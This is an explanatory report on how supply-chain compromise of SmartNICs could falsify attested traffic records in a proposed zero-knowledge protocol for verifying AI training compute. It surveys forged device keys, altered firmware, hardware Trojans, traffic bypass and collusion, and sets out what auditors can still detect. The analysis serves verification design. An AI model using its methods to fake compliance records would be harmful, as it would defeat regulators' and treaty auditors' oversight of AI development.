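# Supply-chain attacks on SmartNIC attestation of AI training

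## What a network card would attest during a training run

A SmartNIC is a network card with its own processors and firmware that can inspect the data passing through it. Large data centres already use these cards to connect their servers. One proposal for checking what an AI developer trains is to have each card compute hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of the traffic between servers during a training run and sign the result for an outside auditor. In a supply-chain attack on this arrangement, someone who handles the card, its keys or its firmware before or during their service life alters them so that the card signs a false record.

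Such records are of interest because some rules depend on how a developer trained a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts as carrying systemic risk if its training took more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations. The regulator has only the developer's report of that figure. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a protocol that would replace that report with evidence, and SmartNICs are one of two devices that could supply part of it. The protocol is also meant for use with treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot check that rivals do the same.

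Two parties recur throughout. The trainer owns the computers and trains the model, and the auditor checks the trainer's claims.

### Why the traffic is evidence

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. In each step, the computers run a batch of data forward through the model's layers, producing intermediate values called activations. They then measure the error in the output, work backward through the layers to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight, and update the weights. Weights, activations and gradients are all tensors (arrays of numbers).

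A large model does not fit in one server, so trainers divide the work among many. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the eight NVIDIA H100 chips in a typical server have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Meta used 16,384 of those chips. In pipeline parallelism, each server holds some of the layers and passes activations forward and gradients back. In fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each server keeps a slice of the model, fetches the other slices when it needs them, and combines its gradients with those of the other servers. Both methods send weights, activations or gradients over the network at every step, and the model, the data and the training procedure determine their contents. An observer could estimate the number of steps fairly well just by counting the exchanges.

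A trainer cannot easily avoid leaving this trail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes fast links between chips as essential to training frontier systems with current techniques. It also notes that a network card receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. An auditor who wants to account for a whole cluster therefore needs every card's record and some reason to believe the list of cards is complete.

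Storing all the traffic is not feasible. Baker and colleagues estimate that the links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. They suggest recording random samples or processing the data as it passes. Hashing is one way to process it.

### Hashes, commitments and the need for a witness

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which the June 2026 protocol assigns to the network device, produces 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

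A Merkle tree extends this to large files. The software cuts the file into chunks, hashes each chunk, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until only one hash, the root, remains. To show later that a particular chunk belonged to the file, the file's owner supplies the chunk and the neighbouring hash at each level. Anyone can then recompute the hashes up to the top of the tree and compare the result with the root. For a one-gigabyte message in 16-kilobyte chunks, the tree has about 65,000 leaves, and the owner supplies 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, along with the chunk.

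Publishing a root commits the owner to the data without disclosing it. The owner cannot later present different data that matches the root. However, someone who can guess the data can check the guess by hashing it. In the formal version of their protocol, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the network device mix a secret key into its hashes and keep that key from the auditor.

However, a commitment does not guarantee that the data is true. Suppose a trainer uses its main cluster for a large model it wants to hide, and prepares a smaller run on a few other machines that it is willing to show. It can commit to every batch, weight and activation of the smaller run, and they will all be consistent with one another. Because of this possibility, which the protocol's designers call "phantom computations", they want a witness that the trainer does not control.

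*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes *AFTUNE*, a scheme without a network card for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records values at the boundaries between blocks of layers, commits to their hashes and may sign them with its own private key. The customer then picks part of the computation to verify. The signature shows which provider issued the hashes, but it cannot show what else the provider's machines were doing at the time. A customer who wants the right model has little need for that information, but a regulator who wants to know about every model needs it.

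### Attestation, step by step

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs it from the moment it powers up. Whoever controls a SmartNIC's firmware controls what the card hashes and what it reports, so before relying on a traffic record, the auditor wants to know which card produced it and what firmware that card was running. Attestation, a device's signed statement about its identity and firmware, is meant to provide this information. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, attestation relies on a hardware root of trust, the component that everybody assumes behaves correctly and on which all later checks depend. In a card, it is typically a small piece of circuitry that starts before anything else and runs code that nobody can rewrite.

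Attestation relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

1. **The card acquires a device key.** This is the private key with which it will sign. O'Gara and colleagues, writing about secure areas in AI chips, recommend generating the pair inside the device. The alternative is to generate it outside, copy it in and delete the original, and anyone who kept a copy could forge the device's reports.
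2. **The maker certifies the key.** It signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine card. Real products use a chain of certificates. In the BlueField-3 card, as NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes it, the factory writes one certificate into protected memory, and the card generates further ones each time it boots. The private key that belongs to the last of them does the signing.
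3. **The card boots and measures its firmware.** Under secure boot, each stage of the start-up checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the check fails. The card also hashes the firmware that it loads, and engineers call this hash a measurement. Secure boot keeps unsigned firmware out, while the measurement identifies which of the signed versions is running.
4. **The card signs the measurement.** The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the card signs it together with the measurement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
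5. **The auditor compares.** It verifies the signature, follows the certificates back to the maker's own, and checks the measurement against a reference value, which is the hash that the approved firmware ought to give. The maker publishes the reference values.

If everything matches, the auditor has good grounds to think that a genuine card is running approved firmware. The exchange has not yet covered traffic, so the auditor must infer that the card's hashes describe real messages, because approved firmware hashes whatever crosses the cable. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that a secure cryptographic module's output should not be trusted if someone has corrupted its input, even if the module processed that input faithfully. The auditor also relies on a single company to certify the key, sign the firmware and publish the value used to check that firmware.

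### The June 2026 protocol

The protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combines three kinds of evidence: what the trainer declares before the run, what it commits to during the run, and what an outside device records on the network. Zero-knowledge proofs link this evidence and convince the auditor that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, so the trainer can keep its weights, data and model design secret. The protocol is a design for ordinary dense pre-training, the first and largest phase of building many models. In June 2026, the three researchers estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away and listed thirteen open problems.

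The protocol requires the same inputs to always give exactly the same bits, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Chips round after every addition, and the order in which they add numbers varies from run to run, so two honest runs drift apart in the last digits. Even a difference that small makes their hashes fail to match. Forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. *OVIG* (2026) avoids the requirement by replaying parts of the training and accepting any difference in gradients that stays within a boundary calibrated on honest replays across different hardware. However, checking that difference requires the numbers themselves, which a traffic record made of hashes does not contain.

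**Before training**, the trainer publishes a single hash:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(initial weights) )

Here H is a hash function, R(·) is a Merkle root and ‖ is concatenation. The specification, which stays private, is a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the model's layers, the numerical precision, the order of the data and the pattern of communication between servers. After the trainer publishes h, the auditor picks random items from the dataset. The trainer performs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. The trainer cannot have prepared the answer before publishing h, because the auditor had not yet picked the items.

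**During training**, the trainer's GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tensors in every layer at every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step. Meanwhile the network device builds Merkle trees over the messages between servers. Both streams enter a chain:

Aₜ = H( Aₜ₋₁ ‖ Cₜ ‖ hₜ ‖ t )

Cₜ is the trainer's commitment for step t, and hₜ is the network device's hash of that step's traffic. The formula omits a fixed label that the protocol adds to each link. Every link contains the one before it, so changing an early link would change all the later ones.

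After training, the auditor signs the last link, which freezes the record, and only then reveals a random seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer must account for. A trainer that knew the seed in advance could cheat on everything the seed doesn't select. The auditor publishes a commitment to the seed before the run, so it cannot change the selection after seeing the record.

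To answer a challenge, the trainer loads the stored weights for the chosen step, reruns the step on its own chips, and produces a proof that the selected values are consistent with the published roots. The proof is about 200 kilobytes. The auditor checks only a sample, so a small enough deviation may escape detection. If the trainer cannot open a selected position, the auditor rejects the run instead of drawing another position. Storage is therefore a constraint, since a hundred steps of weights for a 405-billion-parameter model occupy 81 terabytes. A trainer that does not keep everything needs either checkpoints from which it can replay the run exactly or a variant of the protocol in which the auditor freezes and samples the record one stretch at a time.

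#### A tap or a card

Two devices could serve as the witness. In the design's Tier 1, the auditor installs its own network tap, a separate device on the cable that hashes passing traffic. The auditor trusts the tap because it owns it. In Tier 2, the witness is the SmartNIC in the trainer's server. Its signed firmware reports the Merkle roots over a channel protected by attestation, and the auditor's trust depends on secure boot and the card's identity.

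Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call Tier 2 "weaker than Tier 1 against firmware or supply-chain adversaries", but recommend it because clusters can adopt it on the equipment they already have. They intend it for early adopters while taps become standard. They state that any regime meant to hold against well-resourced adversaries requires Tier 1 throughout. Elsewhere, they object to verification through attested AI chips because a handful of vendors own the designs and international trust cannot rest on any single firm's supply chain. That objection applies equally to an attested SmartNIC.

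Their mathematical analysis assumes that the network device works correctly, so it does not settle the matter. It explicitly excludes a compromised tap, collusion between the tap and the trainer, and doubts about a vendor's root of trust. Tier 2 attestation is also unfinished. The exchange described above gives the auditor a statement about one moment, but a training run needs a card that streams commitments continuously, with rules for replacing its keys and revoking bad ones. As of June 2026, nobody had specified such a protocol from end to end.

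Other designs follow the same general pattern but favor taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes capturing evidence with taps by default, then randomly sampling records that the parties committed to beforehand. nacicankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes captured traffic, or fingerprints of it, as a "ground truth" for later checks, which in SmartNIC attestation would come from the trainer's own equipment.

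### One message between two servers

The protocol's designers illustrate it with a two-layer model split across two servers. Server 1 holds the first layer's weights, W₁, and server 2 holds the second layer's, W₂. At each step, server 1 multiplies a batch of inputs by W₁ and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the activation that server 2 needs.

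Server 1 publishes Merkle roots for the inputs, the product and the activation, then sends the activation to server 2. The network card hashes the outgoing message and publishes its own root. Server 2 finishes the forward pass, computes the error and sends back a gradient in a second message, which the network card also hashes. Both servers update their weights, and the trainer publishes a root for the new weights.

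Some time later the auditor opens the seed, and it selects this step and one number in the activation. Some invented figures help here. Let the relevant row of inputs be (2, −1) and the weights that lead to the selected number be (1.5, 0.5). Inside the zero-knowledge proof, a public program makes five checks:

1. The inputs (2, −1) belong to the data under the trainer's root for the inputs.
2. The weights (1.5, 0.5) belong to the data under the trainer's root for the weights.
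3. The arithmetic is right, 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 2.5, and 2.5 appears in the correct place under the root for the product.
4. ReLU leaves 2.5 unchanged, and 2.5 appears in the correct place under the root for the activation.
5. The same 2.5 appears in the message that the card hashed. The specification determines where to look. If a row of the activation has 1,024 numbers of two bytes each, and the message contains the rows one after another, then number 10 of row 3 (counting from zero) starts at byte 6,164. The trainer supplies the chunk that contains this byte and its path to the card's root, and the program checks that the two bytes encode 2.5.

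The auditor receives the proof and verifies it in milliseconds on a laptop, without having seen any of these numbers.

An invented run could pass the first four checks, because they involve only the trainer's own commitments. The fifth also depends on the root that the card published. Suppose that server 1 used different weights and sent the number 4. If the trainer commits to 2.5, it cannot show that 2.5 is at byte 6,164 of the message, because the card has already published the message's root. If it commits to 4, the multiplication with the declared weights comes out wrong. Either way, the trainer fails a check, as long as the card hashed the message that actually crossed the cable. A card that instead published the root of a message containing 2.5 would let the invented run pass all five checks.

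### What the card does not see

A network card sits at the edge of a server, so it does not carry the data that GPUs inside the server exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between chips. Trainers often split single matrix multiplications across the eight GPUs of a server, a method called tensor parallelism, and combine the partial results over NVLink in every layer. In a run that uses both tensor parallelism and FSDP, only the FSDP exchanges pass through the card. A job small enough for one server can run without sending any training traffic through the card.

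Monitoring traffic closer to the chips would be difficult. Baker and colleagues estimate the traffic there at around a terabyte per second, ten times the rate between servers, over proprietary links that someone would have to replace or modify. They find the links between servers more open and easier to adapt, but warn that the lower visibility there may limit the value of the evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the possibility that secure areas inside the GPUs could hash the internal traffic, but NVIDIA's current version lacks the necessary interface and speed. This approach would also add another attested chip to the chain of trust.

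The other limit is that the fifth check in the example works only if the auditor's program can locate a given number within a message. Real clusters have no stable rule for where it sits. Most trainers use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and the order in which it sends bytes depends on buffer sizes, thread counts and the choice of algorithm. Packets also carry sequence numbers and checksums that the device has to strip out before hashing.

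Some network traffic does not correspond to any committed tensor. For example, suppose three servers sum their gradients by passing a running total around a ring, and their values for one weight are 1, 2 and 4. The first server sends 1, the second adds its value and sends 3, and the third adds its value and gets 7. The trainer may have committed to 1, 2, 4 and 7, but the card has hashed a 3, which the auditor can interpret only by knowing which server added what, and in which order.

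Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this mapping the central open engineering problem of the network record and put it on the critical path to their 36-month estimate. They see three ways to solve it: a modified NCCL with a documented format, a small auditable library that gives the device a tidy copy of each message, or a verifiable mode supported by NVIDIA. Baker and colleagues consider a broader task, in which the auditor uses tapped traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program. They also describe it as unsolved.

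Even with a documented format, an auditor would still need to know which network connection carries which exchange. Software on the trainer's own servers assigns these at the start of a run, so an auditor who accepted the assignment unchecked would be relying on the trainer again. One possible solution is for the tap or the card's firmware to publish its own record of the connections, and for the auditor to reject the run if that record differs from the trainer's assignment.

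## How control of the supply chain could make the card's report false

Many companies work on a SmartNIC before it signs its first traffic record. Engineers design its chip, often around circuit blocks from other companies, and a foundry makes it. Other firms package the chip, load its keys, mount it on a board and ship the card. The card's maker then keeps issuing firmware while the card is in service. Any of them could cause the auditor to receive a false record with a valid signature.

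In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) raised this threat for a related scheme in which the AI chips themselves would log hashes of the weights in their memory. Shavit warned that supply-chain attacks could let a trainer disable or fake the logging undetectably. The paper recommends open designs for the chips' roots of trust but leaves full mitigation out of scope, calling it a major global issue. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) evaluated countermeasures from chip design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

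### Four ways for a record to be false

In the earlier example of two servers, the trainer commits to an activation of 2.5 while server 1 really sends 4, and the card's root exposes the mismatch. Four kinds of failure would hide it:

- *False identity.* The signature comes from something other than the card on the auditor's list, such as a program that holds a copy of the card's key. The program signs the root of a message containing 2.5, which no server ever sent.
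- *Misreported firmware.* The card runs altered firmware that hashes 2.5 in place of 4, but it signs the measurement of the approved version.
- *False record.* The card runs the approved firmware and still publishes the wrong root. Either a hidden circuit hands the firmware different data, or the approved firmware itself contains a hidden function.
- *Bypass.* The card works as intended, but the message containing 4 takes another route. The servers send a decoy containing 2.5 through the card, which hashes it correctly.

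### Why the signature is still valid

The auditor's software checks a signature without using any data from the cable. An altered card passes this check if it holds a certified key and signs the message that an unaltered card would have signed. The fresh random number in the attestation exchange shows that somebody used the key recently, and the certificate shows that the maker once vouched for the key. Neither is evidence about the circuits that use the key. In a bypass, the signed record is accurate but describes the wrong traffic.

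The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly notes that when AI chips attest to the code they run, proving that nobody has tampered with the code requires trusting the hardware's designer and manufacturer and how they manage the keys.

### From circuit design to repair

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages from concept to end of life. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann et al., 2023), a study for Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, examines who handles a design at each step. Both cover chips in general, but similar stages suggest the following risks for a SmartNIC that signs traffic records.

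| Stage | Who has access | Failures it could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design and bought-in blocks | The card maker's engineers, external design houses, suppliers of blocks and design software | All four |
| Fabrication and testing | Foundry and test staff | All four, with more effort |
| Packaging | Packaging firm | False identity, false record, bypass |
| Key provisioning | Whoever loads or certifies device keys | False identity |
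| Firmware build and signing | Developers, holders of the signing key, publishers of reference values | Misreported firmware, false record |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturer, server maker | False identity, false record, bypass |
| Transport | Carriers, distributors, customs, intelligence agencies | All four, within the limits of the card's own protections |
| Installation | The trainer's staff and contractors | Mainly bypass |
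| Updates and repair | The card maker, the trainer, repair firms | All four |

#### The chip

The chip's designers have the most ways to make the report false. Their circuits store the device key, measure the firmware and carry packets to the part that hashes them. A hardware Trojan, which is a deliberate hidden change to the circuits, could affect any of these functions. It might make the card's random numbers predictable, so that an outsider could work out the device key, or it might return the approved measurement whatever firmware is running. Many Trojans have a trigger that keeps the harmful function dormant until a rare input or sequence arrives, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

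Sisejkovic and colleagues score the effort E of inserting a Trojan tailored to a particular design, and its potential impact I:

E = κ / τ

I = τ × δ

Here κ measures how much reverse engineering the attacker has to do, from 1 for readable design code to 3 for a layout and 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 in a place the design's owner trusts and 2 elsewhere. δ is 1 for indirect access to the design and 2 for direct access. An employee of an external design house who can edit the design code scores E = 1/2 = 0.5 and I = 2 × 2 = 4. A foundry employee who alters the layout scores E = 3/2 = 1.5, with the same impact. The researchers chose these ratings, so the results give only a rough ranking, in which external design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat.

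The study assumes the company that owns the design is trustworthy, but an auditor from a rival country has no reason to assume this of a card maker. If τ is also set to 2 for the owner, its own engineers score 0.5 for effort, the lowest on the scale, and 4 for impact, the highest. Bought-in blocks score lower on impact because they reach the rest of the design only through their connections. But in a network card, the bought-in block could be the one that handles the traffic or the keys.

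A foundry receives the layout, which gives the position of every transistor but not what the circuits are for. To falsify traffic records, its staff would have to find the circuits that measure and hash. A generic Trojan that corrupts some arbitrary signal would not require that work, but it would be more likely to break the card than to produce a believable record. A tailored change can be very small. Sisejkovic and colleagues list one that adds no circuitry and instead alters the doping of existing transistors, the impurities that determine how they conduct. Few firms have this access. In 2023 Shavit put the number of plants able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below at under two dozen, so a buyer who distrusts one foundry has few alternatives.

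After fabrication, engineers test the chips. Rekhi and colleagues call this stage security-critical because a compromised test lab would let unchecked chips into circulation. They say Trojans can be inserted inside the chip only before packaging. Sisejkovic and colleagues add that a packaging firm can still put extra hardware in the package, such as an antenna that receives a trigger from outside.

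#### Keys and firmware

An attacker can forge a card's identity without changing any chip. Generating each key inside its card prevents factory staff from keeping a copy, but somebody still has to certify the public key. Whoever controls the certifying key can issue a certificate for a key pair generated on an ordinary computer, and the auditor will then accept that computer's signatures as coming from a real card. They can repeat this for as many fake cards as the trainer needs.

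An attacker in the maker's development team would try to get past secure boot by changing the firmware before the maker signs it. A developer could add a hidden function, or a compromised compiler could add one while turning the source code into machine code. The maker would then compute the reference value from the altered firmware, so the auditor's comparison would succeed even though the approved firmware produces a false record. To make the card misreport which firmware it is running, the attacker would instead have to change the code that measures the firmware.

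Shavit considers whether a chipmaker and a trainer might collude on firmware with a backdoor that disables logging, and suggests that this matters most when the trainer is a powerful state. A trainer could also reinstall old firmware that does not log, if the maker has ever signed such a version and the device does not block a return to it. A SmartNIC's measurement would reveal the old version at the next attestation, but perhaps not if the trainer had restored the newer version by then.

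Auditors have no finished firmware to examine yet. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) reports that its authors know of no published design that commits to tensors as they pass through the network hardware. This makes it hard to estimate how much code an auditor would have to trust, or how many people could change that code.

#### Boards, shipping and the trainer's building

A contract manufacturer mounts the chip on a board with memory, power circuits and connectors. The manufacturer cannot easily redesign the chip, but it can swap a legitimate one for an infected one. Sisejkovic and colleagues rate this swap at an effort of 2.5 and an impact of 2. The manufacturer could also add a component between the chip and the connector, so that the card hashes a different message from the one the cable carries.

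Carriers, distributors and customs officers then handle the finished card. Shavit proposes a chain of custody for AI chips in which the most recent holder is responsible for any that go missing. This would help an auditor count devices, but it would not catch a card that somebody opened, altered and sent on, because that card would not be missing.

The trainer's staff cable the servers at installation, so they could add a card that is missing from the auditor's list, or a link that bypasses the cards, without access to the maker's chips, keys or firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world, but leaves to others the physical monitoring needed to rule out secret communication devices. An auditor of SmartNICs would need similar monitoring inside the cluster. Even then, a card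 that left the factory with a hidden second connection could pass an inspection of the visible cables.

Updates can change a card's firmware at any point in its life, so a card that an inspector approved on delivery may run different code a year later. Shavit notes that a trainer might also put off installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection. Repairs bring in replacement cards with new keys and give the trainer an innocent explanation for gaps in the record. Rekhi and colleagues point out that discarded chips often end up in new hardware, and a retired card's key remains usable until somebody revokes it.

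### Who might want a false record

A trainer acting alone controls installation, repair and the timing of updates. To influence any earlier stage of the supply chain, it would have to recruit an insider or buy a supplier's help. Shavit treats the trainer as a covert adversary, one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Bypass suits such a trainer, and it could also try to extract keys from the cards it owns. Sisejkovic and colleagues say that end users do not typically manipulate hardware. That is reasonable for customers who want their equipment to work, but a trainer evading an auditor has a motive to manipulate it.

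A trainer backed by its government can have much more control over the supply chain. If the country designs and makes its own cards, the government can pressure the firms at every stage in the table. If the country imports them, the government controls customs and everything after the border, and its intelligence services may recruit insiders abroad. Shavit warns that a government might force several firms to contribute chips to one hidden training run. A government could use the same power to make domestic card suppliers cooperate.

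The card maker's government might compel or persuade the maker to certify a false key or sign a special firmware version. Each side's concerns depend on where the cards are. If the United States and China used cards from an American maker to verify a treaty, Chinese auditors would worry that the cards in American data centres give false records. Chinese trainers would worry that the cards in their own data centres spy on them or contain a remote off switch. American auditors might trust the maker but still wonder whether someone had tampered with the cards after they reached China.

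The last adversary is an auditor who wants to use the card to steal secrets. A card that can hash the weights passing through it could also copy them. Leaking them through the traffic record would be slow, because the card would have to send about 25 billion 32-byte hashes to disguise the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights. A short secret would be easier to leak. The network device in the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues holds a hashing key that the auditor must not learn, and a 32-byte key would fit into a single false hash. Because the protocol makes training repeatable to the last bit, the trainer can check for false hashes by replaying a step, computing the hashes itself and comparing them.

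Defending against this last threat conflicts with defending against the others, because a trainer that fears theft wants to open the card, read its firmware and perhaps replace it, while an auditor that fears cheating wants a card that the trainer cannot change.

### When two stages cooperate

Rekhi and colleagues rate how much worse a threat becomes when people at different stages collude, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that all the relevant adversaries work together. For Trojan insertion, these are the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the designer's circuits with blocks from other companies. The severity falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to hit, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout,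 which is easier to detect. Each additional colluder can also insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one escapes detection.

The scale only ranks threats, so a threat at 8 is worse than one at 6 by an unspecified amount. It also leaves out provisioning and deployment, because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip at those stages. These stages may matter most to someone who wants an auditor to accept a false traffic record. Rekhi and colleagues intend analysts to adapt their method to other aims, and applying it to this aim suggests different partnerships.

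An employee who copies device keys during provisioning has no training run to hide, but could supply them to a trainer who does. Together they could imitate a whole set of cards in software, without a Trojan or any skill in chip design. Similarly, a firmware developer can hide a function that falsifies the record, but someone has to activate it at the right time and place. The trainer controls the traffic that passes through the card, so it can supply the trigger. In the white paper's other worked example, the theft of a protected chip design, the threat also grows when attackers combine a manufacturer's knowledge with a user's access to a working chip.

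A board assembler and a carrier gain little by working together, because either can swap a card alone. Each added participant might also reveal the scheme. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a Trojan in an aircraft's processor that requires accomplices at the chip's owner, the design house, the packaging firm and the aircraft builder. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of planning and investment, but argue that cooperation might be more likely than a lone attacker, because a targeted Trojan is so hard to insert in one step. They list the likelihood of such a scheme as an open question. It is presumably higher where one government has influence over all the firms.

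### Documented cases

Public evidence for these attacks varies widely and is weakest for hidden circuits. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that there was no known confirmed case of a hardware Trojan outside research. They mention speculation that one disabled a Syrian radar system before an airstrike. They also ask whether a company that found a Trojan would announce it, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and it remains unconfirmed.

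Interception in transit is much better established. In his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal US National Security Agency document from June 2010. It describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to its targets, installed implants that gave it remote access, and sent the equipment on. Because the account is the agency's own, it is strong evidence that the practice existed, though not of how common it was. The purpose was spying, but an agency with the same access to a shipment of SmartNICs could try to make them report falsely. It would also have to defeat the cards' secure boot and attestation.

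In 2020, the security company F-Secure published *The Fake Cisco*, a report on two counterfeit Cisco network switches it had taken apart. The owner had noticed a problem when the switches stopped working after a software update. F-Secure found that the counterfeiters had bypassed the checks meant to confirm that the hardware and software are genuine. It found no backdoor and thought the motive was probably money. The case is direct physical evidence that counterfeit equipment can enter a customer's network and defeat authenticity checks, although those checks were not remote attestation to an outside auditor.

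The dispute over NVIDIA's H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, concerns the card maker's government. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and, as Fortune (2025) reported, demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China to resume. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* includes the regulator's statement in English. In it, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who, it said, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not identify a backdoor in the H20.

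NVIDIA denied the allegation at once. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company's chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that chips should not have such features. The dispute was unresolved in August 2025. The H20 is a processor, not a network card, but NVIDIA also makes the BlueField cards that could sign traffic records. An attestation from either product could not settle such a dispute, because NVIDIA itself certifies the keys and publishes the reference values.

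## What an auditor can still detect when the cards are compromised

An auditor still has some checks when the cards are compromised, because the June 2026 protocol also uses the trainer's own commitments and random sampling. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate how likely a cheating trainer is to pass, assuming that the network devices report accurately. Dropping that assumption changes the probability a great deal for some kinds of cheating and very little for others.

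### The error bound

Let ε be the probability that the auditor accepts a run that did not follow the declared procedure. With the notation slightly simplified, the bound is:

ε ≤ T·ε_commit + k·[(1 − b)^m + m·n·(1 − c)^j] + (1 − a)^k + (1 + k)·ε_proof + ε_seed + ε_other

T is the number of steps in the run, and k is the number the auditor samples. The trainer has corrupted a share a of the steps, a share b of the layers within a corrupted step, and a share c of the numbers within a corrupted operation. In each sampled step the auditor checks m layers, n matrix multiplications per layer and j numbers per multiplication. A cheating trainer passes only if at least one of the following happens, so the bound adds up their probabilities:

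- **T·ε_commit:** the trainer finds two different values that match one commitment.
- **k·[…]:** the auditor samples a corrupted step but checks only correct layers or correct numbers in it.
- **(1 − a)^k:** the auditor samples no corrupted step at all.
- **(1 + k)·ε_proof:** a zero-knowledge proof of a false statement passes.
- **ε_seed:** the trainer learns the random seed early, or the auditor manages to swap it later.
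- **ε_other:** the sampling is less random than it should be, or someone forges the auditor's signature on the last link of the chain.

The third term dominates. If 1% of steps are corrupt and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing all the corrupt ones is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The other terms can be far smaller. For example, if 1% of the numbers in a matrix product are wrong, checking 4,605 of them leaves a 10^-20 chance of seeing only correct ones.

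Rare corruption is harder to catch. If the trainer alters a single step in a run of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 steps has only a 1% chance of including it. This matters less for rules about compute, because hiding a large amount of training takes more than one altered step.

### Adding the risk of dishonest cards

The bound has no term for dishonest cards, but it is easy to add one. Let q be the probability that the trainer controls the devices it needs, and assume that it then always passes. The overall risk is at most:

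q + (1 − q)·ε

If q is 1%, the result is about 1%, some 230 times the sampling term. More sampling hardly changes it:

| Steps sampled | Chance of missing every corrupt step | Overall risk if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.66% | 1.65% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 1.004% |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 1.000% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also discuss a future version that would prove every step. It would remove the sampling term, but the overall risk would still be about 1%.

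The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate q. For q to be as small as the sampling term, the auditor would have to be 99.996% sure that the cards are not compromised. Using more cards does not necessarily reduce q, because one stolen certifying key or altered firmware release can affect all of them.

A trainer with dishonest cards can still fail the audit in some cases, because several of the protocol's checks never use the traffic record.

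### Four ways to under-declare compute

A trainer can try to evade a compute threshold by declaring a smaller run than the one it carries out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do this and propose checks for each.

| What the trainer hides | Checks that do not use the traffic record | Checks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| A wider model | Open one of the initial weights | None needed |
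| A deeper model | Compare activations and gradients at the last declared layer | Compare the amount of traffic with the declared depth |
| More data | Open inputs and look for them in the committed dataset | None needed |
| More steps | None | Count the exchanges between servers |

A wider model has larger weight matrices, so its Merkle tree has a different shape. The auditor can detect this with one request for the weight at a particular position, because the trainer cannot supply a path that fits the declared shape.

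Suppose a trainer declares 100 layers but runs 120. Its commitments stop at layer 100, but it computed the model's error from the output of layer 120. The committed activations therefore do not lead to the committed result, and the gradients at layer 100 are also wrong. The auditor can catch the trainer without measuring traffic between servers, which would also grow with the extra layers.

Extra data shows up because the declaration fixes which items belong in each batch. If the trainer uses r times as much data as it committed to, a share 1 − 1/r of the steps contain items from outside the committed dataset. With Q random checks, the chance of catching this is:

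1 − r^(−Q)

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a trainer that used ten times the declared data. Reaching the same chance takes seven checks if the trainer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% more than declared.

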